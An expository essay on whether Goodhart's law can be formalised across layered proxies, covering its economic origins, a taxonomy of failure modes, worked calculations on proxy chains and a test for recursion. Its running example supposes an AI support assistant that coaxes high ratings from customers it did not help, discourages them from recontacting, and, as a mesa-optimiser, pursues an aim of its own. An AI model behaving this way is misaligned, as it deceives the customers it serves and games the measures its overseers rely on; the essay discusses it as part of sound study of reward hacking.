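# Whether a Recursive Goodhart Effect Can Be Formalised, and What It Would Imply

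## Goodhart's law with a single proxy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted it to measure once they optimise it. A ministry that funds schools by their test results will usually get higher results, but those results will reveal less about what pupils have learned. Most discussion of the law concerns one measure and one aim. In practice measures are often layered, so that one measure stands in for another or is chosen because it did well on another. A recursive Goodhart effect would be an error that grows, or changes in kind, from one layer to the next. Formalising such an effect requires an exact account of a single layer, for which the mathematics is short.

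### Goodhart's wording and Strathern's

The law began as an aside about British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and was assigned to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that stability as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since it meant that interest rates alone should be enough to control the money supply. The limits were abolished in 1971, and within two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the relationship predicted.

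Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that such relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He argues that in Britain the reform itself changed behaviour, because banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Critics blamed lax policy instead. He described the pattern in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists that paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", as the first to refer to the law.

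A real correlation can still collapse when policy-makers act on it. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines policy-makers who notice that births follow sales of wedding rings and restrict ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. It depended on customs that people could drop as soon as they became hard to follow.

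The better-known wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example is the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. Strathern's sentence is easy to use in other fields because it needs no econometrics, but it drops Goodhart's "tend to" and makes the failure sound total. A measure may lose only part of its value when it is optimised, and we can calculate how much remains once the terms are defined exactly.

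### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) supplies most of the vocabulary. A decision-maker faces a set of options, or possible states of the world. The *goal* G gives each option a number for how good it really is. Nobody knows G well enough to act on it directly, so the decision-maker uses a *proxy* M, a measurable quantity that also gives each option a number. In a *Goodhart effect*, the link between M and G weakens or reverses when somebody optimises M. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "collapse", which is stronger than some of their cases require.

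*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the decision-maker pursues the proxy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up, the decision-maker keeps only options with M above some threshold c, and a higher c means more pressure. A handier version is best-of-n sampling, which OpenAI analyses in a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law. The decision-maker draws n options at random, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the top one. Pressure then rises with n, though slowly. OpenAI measures pressure by KL divergence, an information-theoretic measure of how far the optimised distribution has moved from the original. For best-of-n this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand options and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

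Optimising M can spoil its link with G in four ways, on Manheim and Garrabrant's account:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches extreme options, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the decision-maker intervenes to raise the proxy, and the intervention does not pass through to the goal.
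- *Adversarial*: another agent, with a goal of its own, exploits the fact that the proxy is in use.

### Selecting for noise

The regressional mechanism has the simplest model, and much of the later mathematics builds on it:

$$M = G + \text{error}.$$

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will on average be worse players than their height suggests, because some of the height that put them at the top of the list did nothing for their play.

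Suppose that G is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the error is independent of G and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The correlation between M and G is then 1/√(1 + σ²), which equals 0.9 when σ is about 0.48. A proxy with that correlation would be excellent compared with most real metrics.

Now draw 1,000 options and keep the one with the highest M. M is itself bell-shaped, so the winner's expected score, counted in standard deviations of M, is the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the exact integral. For the largest of n draws it reads

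$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ the probability that a draw falls below x. A close shortcut, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, is (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 1,000 it gives 3.24.

The goal follows by ordinary regression to the mean. When two bell-shaped quantities have correlation ρ, an option that stands z standard deviations up on one of them stands, on average, ρz up on the other. The winner therefore scores 3.24 on the proxy and 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 on the goal. Without the rescaling, in units of the goal, M reads 3.60 for the winner, of which 2.92 is goal and 0.68 is lucky error. (These are averages. The goal value of a single winner scatters around 2.92 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.54.)

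Anyone who took the proxy at face value would therefore be predictably disappointed. But 2.92 is still a very good result, since an option picked at random has an expected goal value of 0 and choosing by G itself would have given 3.24. More selection pressure also raises the goal value. The best of ten options scores 1.54 on the proxy and 1.38 on the goal, and the best of a hundred scores 2.51 and 2.26. The gap between the two scores widens with n, but under these assumptions the goal value keeps rising however much pressure is applied.

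The correlation between M and G is 0.9 among all options, but in the same model it falls to about 0.54 among the top one per cent by proxy score. The proxy separates good options from bad ones well, but separates excellent options from very good ones rather poorly. This is a Goodhart effect, but its only harm is that results fall short of what their scores suggest. Because the gap between score and result can grow without the result getting worse, any claim that errors build up over several layers has to specify which of the two it means.

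Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian estimate removes the predictable part of the disappointment. In the example it would multiply every raw score by 0.81, so that 3.60 becomes 2.92 and the forecast is right on average. This doesn't improve the choice, because multiplying all scores by 0.81 leaves their order unchanged. With other error distributions, the correction can improve the choice too. If the error were always exactly +10 or −10, with even odds, one could tell from almost every score which error it contained and subtract it. But the correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which is often uncertain for a proxy in real use. The effect also depends on the shape of the error distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same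 model and finds only a very weak Goodhart's law with bell-shaped errors, whereas errors with thick enough tails can make M and G negatively correlated among the top scores.

### When the relationship itself changes

In the regressional case, the relationship between M and G stays the same, and selection only exposes the noise. The other mechanisms change that relationship and can do real damage.

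Extremal effects occur when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy was checked. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear, so its readings no longer relate to wind damage as they did in ordinary weather. The proxy may also have been a simplification from the start, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. Weak optimisation may not reveal either problem. Suppose a normally distributed proxy is reliable up to three standard deviations above its mean and worthless beyond. The best of ten options lies beyond that point in about 1.3 per cent of trials, and the best of a thousand in about 74 per cent. A team that tested the proxy by choosing from ten options would almost certainly conclude that it works.

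Causal Goodhart effects require an intervention. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, people carrying umbrellas are a fair sign of rain, but carrying one does not make it rain. Selecting days with many umbrellas would still find wet days, and the proxy fails only when someone gets more people to carry them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of intervention. The decision-maker can change the metric directly, like a teacher who alters grades. The decision-maker can also fix a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, which cuts the connection, or change a cause that the two share. If a teacher drills test technique, for instance, scores on two different tests may both rise while the correlation between them falls. Changing a shared cause need not leave anyone worse off than before, but a strong intervention may achieve less than a moderate one.

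The standard example of the adversarial mechanism is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. The British authorities paid for dead snakes as a proxy for fewer live ones, and people reportedly bred cobras to collect the reward, though the story may not be true. An adversary can also do harm without a bounty. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model, the decision-maker's metric is the goal plus some other factor X. An agent who knows this selects beforehand for options in which a high X coincides with what the agent wants. X may be unrelated to the agent's goal across the full set of options, but the two go together among the options that survive both rounds of selection, so the decision-maker ends up choosing options that serve the agent's goal.

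Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. They give no measurements to support this order, and exceptions are easy to find (the cobra breeders, for example, did not need much optimising power). Even so, a proxy's success against noise under weak optimisation is poor evidence that it will withstand the other mechanisms.

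### A support assistant with two proxies

One example can show how the terms extend to more than one layer. A company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions. The goal, G, is that the assistant solves the customer's problem. The company cannot observe this directly, so it asks each customer for a rating, M1, after the conversation. M1 is a proxy for G in the ordinary sense, and it can be too high or too low. A customer may give five stars to a friendly answer that later turns out to be wrong, or one star to a correct answer because the refund rules are strict.

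Ratings are slow to collect, and training an assistant takes very many of them. So the company trains a *reward model*, a machine-learning model that predicts human preferences, and uses its predictions as the training target. OpenAI gives the same reason for using reward models to align systems such as GPT-3: people need a lot of effort to check whether an answer is helpful or accurate, while predicting their verdict takes little. In the example, the reward model reads a conversation and predicts the rating. Its prediction is M2, a proxy for M1, which is a proxy for G. The three form a *proxy chain*, and the company optimises the assistant for M2. OpenAI's post notes that human preferences can themselves fail to capture what matters, but sets the issue aside to keep the analysis clean. That is reasonable for studying one link, but in a chain it leaves out the link between M1 and G.

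The mechanisms can enter at either link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before results decline, describes a causal case. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, the reward model may learn to credit length itself, and optimising against it then produces answers that are longer but no more useful. That error arises between M2 and M1. An assistant that learned to coax five stars out of customers whose problems it had not solved would break the link between M1 and G, and a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would fully reward the coaxing. The paper describes the models of 2022 as too weak to manipulate their proxies on purpose, and cautions that its measured trends might not hold once models can do so.

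The company trained several reward models and kept the one that most accurately predicted the ratings in a test set of conversations held back from training. A reward model is an *evaluator*, the general word for anything that assigns scores, and accuracy on the test set is a *meta-metric*, a score for choosing between evaluators. Test accuracy is outside the chain because it applies to reward models rather than answers, so it is not a proxy for solved problems in the way that a rating is. But the company still optimised it by choosing the best of several models. A reward model that gave low scores to the friendly wrong answers would lose accuracy, because the test compares its predictions with the ratings.

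## What a recursive Goodhart effect could mean

The company could test its reward models against something better than ratings by phoning a sample of customers a week later to ask whether the problem had come back. But some customers will not pick up and others will have forgotten, so a critic could ask how well the phone checks track solved problems, and by what standard the company knows. Kaj_Sotala (2020) shared an argument built on this difficulty, by the blogger nostalgebraist, on the discussion forum LessWrong under the title "Recursive Goodhart's Law".

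### The argument from standards

Nostalgebraist starts from advice that sounds obvious, which is to behave in ways that are less exposed to Goodhart's law. The trouble comes when one has to justify the advice to someone who doesn't already accept it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who says that optimising a proxy gave bad results needs a standard for judging results.
2. Any standard that people can write down is another proxy, with "Goodhart problems of its own".
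3. The comparison therefore sets one proxy against another and never reaches the goal itself.

Suppose Alice follows cautious rules of thumb, Bob computes the best possible action according to his model of the world, and Alice ends up with more money. This example supports caution only if we score both of them by their winnings, and anyone who accepts that score has accepted that there is some function whose maximum is the one true target. A sceptic could then reasonably ask why Bob shouldn't get a better model and keep maximising.

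Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, defended the argument in the thread below the post. In his view, people who write down a "true goal" and a "proxy" have probably written down two proxies of different quality. He also conceded that nostalgebraist was saying true things more than trying to convince anyone.

### Goals that nobody can measure

Brendan Long objected in the same thread that Goodhart's law concerns the difficulty of specifying a measurable target that matches a goal, and that this difficulty does not show that the goal is missing. Long imagines a donor who wants fewer COVID-19 cases and picks a charity by its effect on the official case numbers. The charity could use the money to bribe people not to report cases. The donor still has a definite goal (fewer actual infections, by acceptable means), even though nobody can measure it directly.

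The objection also applies to the support assistant. A customer's router either works after the conversation or it doesn't, and a five-star rating for a wrong answer is a mistake even if the company never finds out. So nostalgebraist's conclusion holds for what people can demonstrate about a proxy, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether the proxy is bad. Kaj_Sotala replied to Long that having fewer cases is itself probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that anyone who follows the chain of purposes far enough is likely to reach something without a clear definition. That seems right about ultimate goals, but Long's point still holds for any goal the donor is content to stop at.

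The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* goes further and denies that every standard is a proxy. It argues that a direct measurement of an output or an input measures something people care about, not a stand-in for it, so nobody can game it. This is plausible for tonnes of steel but much less so for customer support, where the countable output is closed tickets and a ticket can close without a solution. The post also says that some inputs, such as public trust, are hard to measure. A manager can end the regress by declaring that the counted output is what the firm wants. This may be sensible, but it does not show that the count was the goal all along.

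### Goals that may not be coherent

David Manheim, co-author of the four-part taxonomy of Goodhart effects, doubted that a proxy always stands for a definite goal. A goal can be coherent even if it is too complex to state, but he thinks that individuals' goals are not coherent and is certain that groups' goals are not. He cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. His example is a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. The child will have a tantrum whatever it buys, and no metric for choosing would have helped. Manheim calls this a failure to decide what one wants rather than a Goodhart effect. Demski and Garrabrant also list not knowing what we want as a separate problem.

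A commenter called Dagon answered that one may be unable to tell an incoherent goal from a chaotically complex one. Manheim replied that a model flexible enough to fit any behaviour predicts nothing. Experimental evidence supports his side. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites experiments in which people systematically violate the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, and concludes that a coherent utility function rarely exists even for one person.

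How much this matters depends on how much coherence a Goodhart effect requires, and the answer is less than one might expect. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The goal depends on several features of the world, the proxy on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature that it omits down to its lowest possible value. Neth's worked example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. The goal is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the available combinations satisfy

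$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

A proxy that counts only happiness pushes happiness (x) up to about 4.25 and beauty (y) down to 0. From a starting point of x = y = 3, the goal's value falls from 6 to 4.25. From x = y = 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below 0.

Neth then looks for conditions under which proxy optimisation must leave people worse off than they were. One sufficient condition is that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every available state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. This condition requires only a possibly incomplete ordering of outcomes from worse to better. A weaker condition is that the best available state does not have all the omitted features at their minimum. It requires only that a best state exists, but it guarantees only that proxy optimisation will miss that state.

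People with incomplete preferences can therefore still suffer a Goodhart effect if they rank the result below the starting point. Manheim's objection applies fully only where preferences are cyclic or leave the relevant outcomes unranked. However, Neth's results concern the long-run outcome of optimisation and don't show when the decline would happen.

### Proxies that are good enough

A regress of standards would be harmless if one of the standards were safe to optimise. The commenter betulaster recalled getting through university by studying past exam papers instead of the subjects, and confessing this to a professor. The professor replied that if an exam is well made, only someone intelligent enough to pass it fairly can cheat on it.

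Against this reply, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical number of bits went into specifying the proxy. Such an agent would do better with a policy chosen without knowledge of the true reward. In the reply's favour, the paper also shows that for any number of bits, there is a proxy that improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

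The professor's exam fits both results. It holds up against students who have old papers and a few weeks to prepare, but not against a student who could get into the exam office at night. A proxy is safe only against optimisers up to a certain strength. Dagon made a similar point from practical experience, saying that working out the range in which a measurement is good enough takes effort but is usually achievable, except perhaps in theoretical work on AI.

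### Preferences without a fixed function

Demski liked the post but would not treat all intelligent behaviour as the maximisation of some function. People can write down a function that roughly represents their preferences, he argued, and the Goodhart-like risk comes from holding on to it after the preferences have changed. The error is then a gap between a frozen function and preferences that keep moving, and no final function has to stand at the end of the regress. Machine learning gives him an example. Developers want a model that generalises well to new cases, a task for which they can only ever supply proxies, and so they deliberately soften the optimisation. One of their methods is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. (Demski has also made a formal proposal for caution at every level, which needs more machinery than the thread supplies.)

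His view removes the need for a last standard, but it doesn't make preferences any easier to learn. Neth considers the related idea that an agent with orderly preferences automatically has a utility function, since standard theorems show that such an agent behaves as if it were maximising one. He points out that learning someone's preferences is then equivalent to learning their utility function. A designer who wants a machine to follow people's preferences still needs a proxy for them.

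### Goals that gain when their proxies are optimised

Even where a definite goal G exists and the proxy M differs from it, optimising M need not hurt G. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising M raises G by no more than maximising G would, is a tautology. The second, that strongly maximising M eventually lowers G, is a substantive claim, and it is false for many pairs of goal and proxy.

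The proof takes one line. For any goal G that suffers from optimisation of M, define a second goal

$$G' = 2M - G.$$

In familiar circumstances M and G are roughly equal, so M and G′ are too, and M looks like an equally good proxy for G and G′. Suppose hard optimisation takes M from 10 to 20 while G falls from 10 to 4. G′ then rises from 10 to 36, a bigger gain than M's.

Hardly anyone wants anything like G′. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong describes a nail factory that counts straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails. G′ would then be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. His more natural example is someone who cares about total or average welfare and uses "do the best for the worst off" as a cautious proxy. One commenter doubted even this case, expecting that moving from 90 to 100 per cent weight on the worst off would lower average welfare.

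In reply to objections, Armstrong argued that people expect ordinary Goodhart effects because of something specific they know about human values, and that this expectation needs explaining. Another commenter tried to defend the law by restating it as a default. Hard optimisation leads into unfamiliar conditions, and a correlation in familiar conditions is not by itself a reason to expect one there. So, without another reason to expect the correlation to continue, the goal will drift back towards its average. This default applies to GDP and human flourishing, but not to GDP and "twice GDP minus flourishing", because the formula ties those two together.

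The repair is a persuasive rule of thumb but not a theorem, and theorems of this kind are hard to find. *Constructing Goodhart* describes the search for a simple model in which optimising something very close to the goal gives worse results than not optimising at all, and calls the task "surprisingly non-trivial". When the proxy is the goal with random error, more optimisation still improves the goal on average in many cases, as in the bell-curve example with a thousand options.

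An error at every level of the regress does not necessarily cause harm at every level. *All I know is Goodhart* expresses the goal as G = M + W, where M is the proxy and W is the unknown difference between the two. If every possible W is as likely as −W, the differences average out to zero, so an agent that knows its proxy is imperfect will still maximise it.

If the agent also knows that maximising M would leave G lower than some default policy would, the possible differences no longer cancel, because that knowledge rules out more of them on one side than on the other. The agent then does best to maximise M plus the expected value of W. Nostalgebraist's argument establishes only that some W exists at every level, and a case for caution also needs information about W's direction. Even that may not be enough. A commenter objected that an agent barred from one gamed policy may find another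 that the restriction does not cover.

### What a formal model has to fix

A modeller can get past the regress by stipulating G, which means declaring some function to be the goal and studying what happens to it. The bell-curve calculations did this, and so does Neth, whose true utility function can't be written down by anybody in the model. Experimenters can do the same. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes work in which researchers trained a reward model on a "gold standard" reward function, optimised a language model against the reward model, and judged the outcome by the gold standard. The gold standard serves as the goal so that the experimenters can see the damage done by optimising against the reward model, though nobody supposes it is what people really want.

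This concedes a true target, as Nostalgebraist could object, but only inside the model. The results show how much of an assumed goal would be lost if a given proxy were optimised to a given degree. That is enough to settle whether errors can grow from level to level under given assumptions, but not whether any real goal resembles the assumed one.

The alternative is to compare only adjacent levels. The support company can observe both the ratings M1 and the predicted ratings M2, so it can measure how they diverge as it optimises the assistant. It cannot extend the finding to G without a further assumption. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* considered an agent that builds "a proxy of its proxy" and uses the gap between the two proxies to model the unseen gap between its original proxy and the goal. The commenter thought this would probably require unjustified assumptions about the goal.

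That worry looks well founded, since coaxed five-star ratings would leave M1 and M2 in agreement while neither tracked G. Another commenter gave the example of his own sense of beauty. A function that predicts what he finds beautiful can be tested only against his stated judgements, not against the sense behind them.

### Four structures

"Recursive" could describe at least four arrangements, and the support company might meet all of them.

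In a *regress of standards*, the company judges the ratings by phone checks, the phone checks by engineers' visits, and the visits by some further standard. This is the structure nostalgebraist describes, and it can arise without anyone training or selecting anything.

A *proxy chain*, such as the one from solved problems through ratings to predicted ratings, can always gain another link. If the reward model is too slow to score every draft answer, the company may train a smaller model to imitate it, and the smaller model's scores become M3. The company then optimises the assistant for M3 and hopes that M2, M1 and G improve too.

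The company used *selection by a meta-metric* when it kept the reward model with the best test accuracy. Online businesses can also use scores that rate their metrics, because they often judge an experiment by a fast measure when the outcome they care about takes months. *PROXIMA* (2026) gives a framework for scoring how reliable these fast measures are. It includes a check for user groups where the measure gives the wrong signal even though the overall correlation is high, and the paper suggests this check as an early warning of Goodhart-style degradation. Once teams use the score to choose their metrics, rather than only to describe them, they are optimising the score as well.

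In *repeated replacement*, the company changes metrics over time as the assistant learns to game each one. The company notices that the assistant coaxes customers into giving high ratings, so it switches to the share of customers who do not contact it again within a week. The assistant learns to discourage them from doing so, and the company looks for a third metric. Some writers call this pattern a proxy treadmill.

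A short forum comment from 2026 uses "recursive Goodhart" for a version of repeated replacement, which makes the label ambiguous. The commenter predicts that each change to the optimisation system will shrink the error but spread it over more dimensions. When the system can no longer reach a high score by a simple route, it will find a more complicated one, and the remaining failures will be subtler and possibly more harmful. The comment suggests language models that receive more and more training on human feedback as an example, but offers no measurements. The effect it describes arises entirely from the optimiser's reaction to the change, while in nostalgebraist's regress nothing reacts to the new standard.

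### A test for recursion

A Goodhart effect could be called recursive if an error at one level changes what the next level optimises. This test is a proposal, and no published result supports it. Several layers of error are not enough, since the errors can just add up.

To make this exact, call the goal M₀ and suppose that people obtain each new measure by choosing, from a set C of candidates, the one that agrees best with the measure they already have:

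$$M_{k+1} = \underset{m \in C}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; A(m, M_k).$$

Here A is a score for agreement, such as accuracy on a test set. Training a model counts as a choice in this sense because it picks one setting of the model's parameters out of very many. Now suppose we remove the error in Mₖ and choose again, so that the candidates have to agree with Mₖ₋₁, which Mₖ stands in for. If a different candidate wins, the error has entered the next level's target, and the link is recursive. If Mₖ₊₁ is instead just Mₖ plus new error that doesn't depend on the error in Mₖ, the errors only accumulate.

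A noisy thermometer behind a noisy display is a case of accumulation. If the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees and the display adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, the combined error has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 degrees. Somebody who used the display to find the warmest of a thousand rooms would suffer a Goodhart effect, but if both errors are normally distributed, it would be the same effect as with a single instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The display's error depends on neither the temperature nor the thermometer's error, so one can merge the two levels into one without changing the result.

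A small change makes the link recursive. Suppose the manufacturer tries several displays and keeps the one whose readings stay closest to the thermometer's, and the thermometer reads two degrees high near an oven. A display that happened to subtract those two degrees would show the correct temperature near the oven. The manufacturer would reject it for disagreeing with the thermometer, so the thermometer's error would determine which display the customer gets.

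Selection by a meta-metric works in the same way, since the test set favours reward models that share the customers' weakness for friendly wrong answers. A proxy chain is not recursive if its levels only add noise, but the link from ratings to reward model is, because training fits the model to the customers' mistakes as well as their good judgements. Replacement is recursive when the company designs each new metric around the failure of the last, but not when it rotates its metrics on a fixed timetable. A regress of standards optimises nothing by itself, so it is not recursive in this sense until the company redesigns the ratings to match the phone checks.

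A recursive link does not necessarily make things worse. A reward model too crude to detect friendliness cannot learn to over-reward it, so the candidates' limits filter out part of the error. The top of a hierarchy may also constrain the levels below it, which some writers call a proxy cascade.

### A model with its own objective

The hardest case for the test is *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a model that is itself an optimiser and pursues an objective that it acquired along the way. The standard reference is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and colleagues. Maier and colleagues cite it for the related term "inner misalignment", which they use for any gap between the trained model and the best possible model for its objective. They divide that gap into three errors:

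- *Approximation error*: no model of the chosen type can represent the best solution.
- *Estimation error*: the training data are only a finite sample of the cases that the model will meet.
- *Optimisation error*: training stops before it has found the best model for those data.

None of these requires the model to have an objective. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. Under the test, the link from data to classifier is recursive, since an accident of the sample became part of the training target. But the optimisation ends there, because the classifier labels pictures and does not search for ways to bring anything about. Anyone who relies on the labels is only exposed to the mistakes it already makes.

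Suppose, by contrast, that the support assistant came out of training with the aim of ending each conversation with a pleased customer. This aim is close to M2 but not identical, and the assistant looks for answers that serve it. A second round of optimisation, which continues after training, now targets the discrepancy between M2 and that aim. The case is therefore recursive under the test, and in a strong form, because training has passed on an optimiser, whereas the other structures pass on a measure. If the company later corrected the reward model, the assistant's aim would not change until somebody retrained it.

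Applying the test requires knowing whether the assistant has an aim, and its behaviour may not show this. Dagon and Demski had the same problem with human values. Demski agreed that any set of actions can be justified by some set of values, and added that people judge values by more than behaviour. For a trained model, that would mean examining how it computes its answers as well as the answers themselves.

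### Existing formal work

Searches of preprints and the web up to October 2026 found no paper that formalises a Goodhart effect over many levels, under this name or a similar one. The searches left out some likely labels, such as "meta-Goodhart" and "iterated Goodhart", so this is only weak evidence that no such paper exists.

Several papers come close to formalising a recursive Goodhart effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts earlier formalisations of Goodhart's law into three groups. The first is set within reinforcement learning. The second concerns building machine-learning models that can withstand the Lucas critique, an argument from economics that statistical relationships shift when policy changes. The third is general and depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the proxy's error. The paper extends this general approach, using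 one goal and one proxy.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes more complex systems, in which a higher-level policy steers a search for results that score well. It treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator alone, and ties optimisation pressure to how aggressively the policy searches against that evaluator. Two systems with the same evaluator can therefore differ in how far they exploit it. But the scheme has only one evaluator, and nothing selects that evaluator by a further score.

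Maier and colleagues come nearest to a model with several levels. They distinguish the developer's intent G, the objective M as it would apply to all real-world cases, the version M̃ that developers can compute from finite data, and the model that training actually produces. When they turn to Goodhart's law, however, they work with the single difference between M̃ and G and apply one-level results to it. That difference is a sum:

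$$\tilde{M} - G = (\tilde{M} - M) + (M - G).$$

Once M̃ is fixed, the sum is enough to study selection by M̃, just as the combined error was enough for the thermometer. But the sum cannot show how the two terms affect each other. If developers rewrote M after seeing which models scored well on M̃, an error in the data would change the objective, and the two terms would no longer be separate mistakes.

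## Chains of proxies and how much of the goal survives each step

Suppose the support company adds three imitations of its reward model, each cheaper than the last, making a chain of five proxies. It optimises the assistant for the last proxy, M5, alone and hopes that the goal, G, improves too. How much G improves depends on the quality of each link and, to a surprising degree, on whether the errors in different links tend to go in the same direction. The simplest assumption is that errors at different levels are unrelated.

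### Links with independent errors

Put every measure on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let each proxy be a diluted copy of the one before it plus fresh bell-shaped noise:

$$M_k = \rho_k M_{k-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho_k^2}\;\varepsilon_k, \qquad M_0 = G.$$

Here ρₖ is the correlation between Mₖ and Mₖ₋₁, and the noise εₖ is independent of everything earlier in the chain. Since the new noise has no correlation with the goal, each link simply multiplies the existing correlation by ρₖ:

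$$\operatorname{corr}(G, M_n) = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_n.$$

The algebra is standard, but applying it to a Goodhart effect over several levels is an extension of the one-link example, not a published theorem. The same is true of every later chain calculation without a source.

Five links with a correlation of 0.9 each leave a correlation of 0.59 between M5 and the goal. If the company draws 1,000 options and keeps the one with the highest M5, the winner scores on average 3.24 on M5, 2.92 on M4, 2.62 on M3, 2.36 on M2, 2.13 on M1 and 1.91 on the goal. The company would have to choose from roughly 1.5 million options to raise the average goal score to 2.92, which a single link would give with 1,000.

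The loss is geometric, so ten links would leave a correlation of 0.35 and a goal value of about 1.13. The loss never turns into harm under these assumptions, because the product of positive correlations is positive and more selection always raises the goal a little. As with the noisy thermometer and its display, a single proxy with a correlation of 0.59 would behave exactly like the original chain. The order of the links doesn't matter. The product of the correlations cannot exceed the smallest one, so a single link of 0.5 caps the chain at 0.5 however good the others are.

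### Lost information stays lost

An engineer might hope to repair the damage further down, with a last model clever enough to see through the mistakes of the earlier ones. Information theory limits this hope. The *mutual information* I(G; M) is the number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about G, on average. The *data-processing inequality* applies when M2 depends on G only through M1, and it reads

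$$I(G; M_2) \le I(G; M_1).$$

The proof takes two lines. We can split the information that M1 and M2 jointly carry about G in two ways:

$$I(G; M_1) + I(G; M_2 \mid M_1) = I(G; M_2) + I(G; M_1 \mid M_2).$$

The second term on the left is the information M2 adds about G once M1 is known. It is zero because M2 depends on G only through M1. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. If the goal and the measures are jointly normal, the information equals −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the goal and the measure. One link with a correlation of 0.9 therefore carries 1.20 bits about the goal, and a chain of five such links carries 0.31.

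The inequality limits information, but a measure can become more useful without gaining any. In the earlier example, where the error is always exactly +10 or −10, a second measure that detects and subtracts the error adds no information to the first, yet it is a much better score to maximise. A later link can therefore correct a poor use of the information it receives. This cannot happen in the bell-curve chain, because ranking options by the raw score is already optimal there.

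The condition about access to G may not hold for a reward model, which predicts ratings but reads the conversation, where there is evidence about whether the problem was solved. If a rating partly reflects the customer's mood that day, a model trained on thousands of ratings will average the moods out, and its predictions may track solved problems better than any single rating does. It will not average out customers' tendency to rate friendly wrong answers highly. So a link can improve on its predecessor where the predecessor's errors were random, but it usually inherits the systematic ones.

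### Correlation is not transitive

Without independence, the two correlations on either side of M1 no longer determine the correlation across it. Write a for the correlation between G and M1, and b for the one between M1 and M2. Then

$$\operatorname{corr}(G, M_2) = ab + r\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

where r is the correlation that remains between G and M2 once M1 is held fixed. Independent errors make r zero and leave the product ab. In general r can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Two links of 0.9 are therefore compatible with an overall correlation as low as 0.62 or as high as 1. The upper end is the case of the moods: the ratings are noisy, and the reward model has recovered the goal exactly.

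The lower end matters more for safety. With a and b both positive, the overall correlation is certain to be positive only if ab is larger than the square root, and squaring both sides reduces this to

$$a^2 + b^2 > 1.$$

Most people who work with metrics would be pleased with a correlation of 0.7, but two links of that strength just fail the condition, because the squares of the correlations add up to 0.98.

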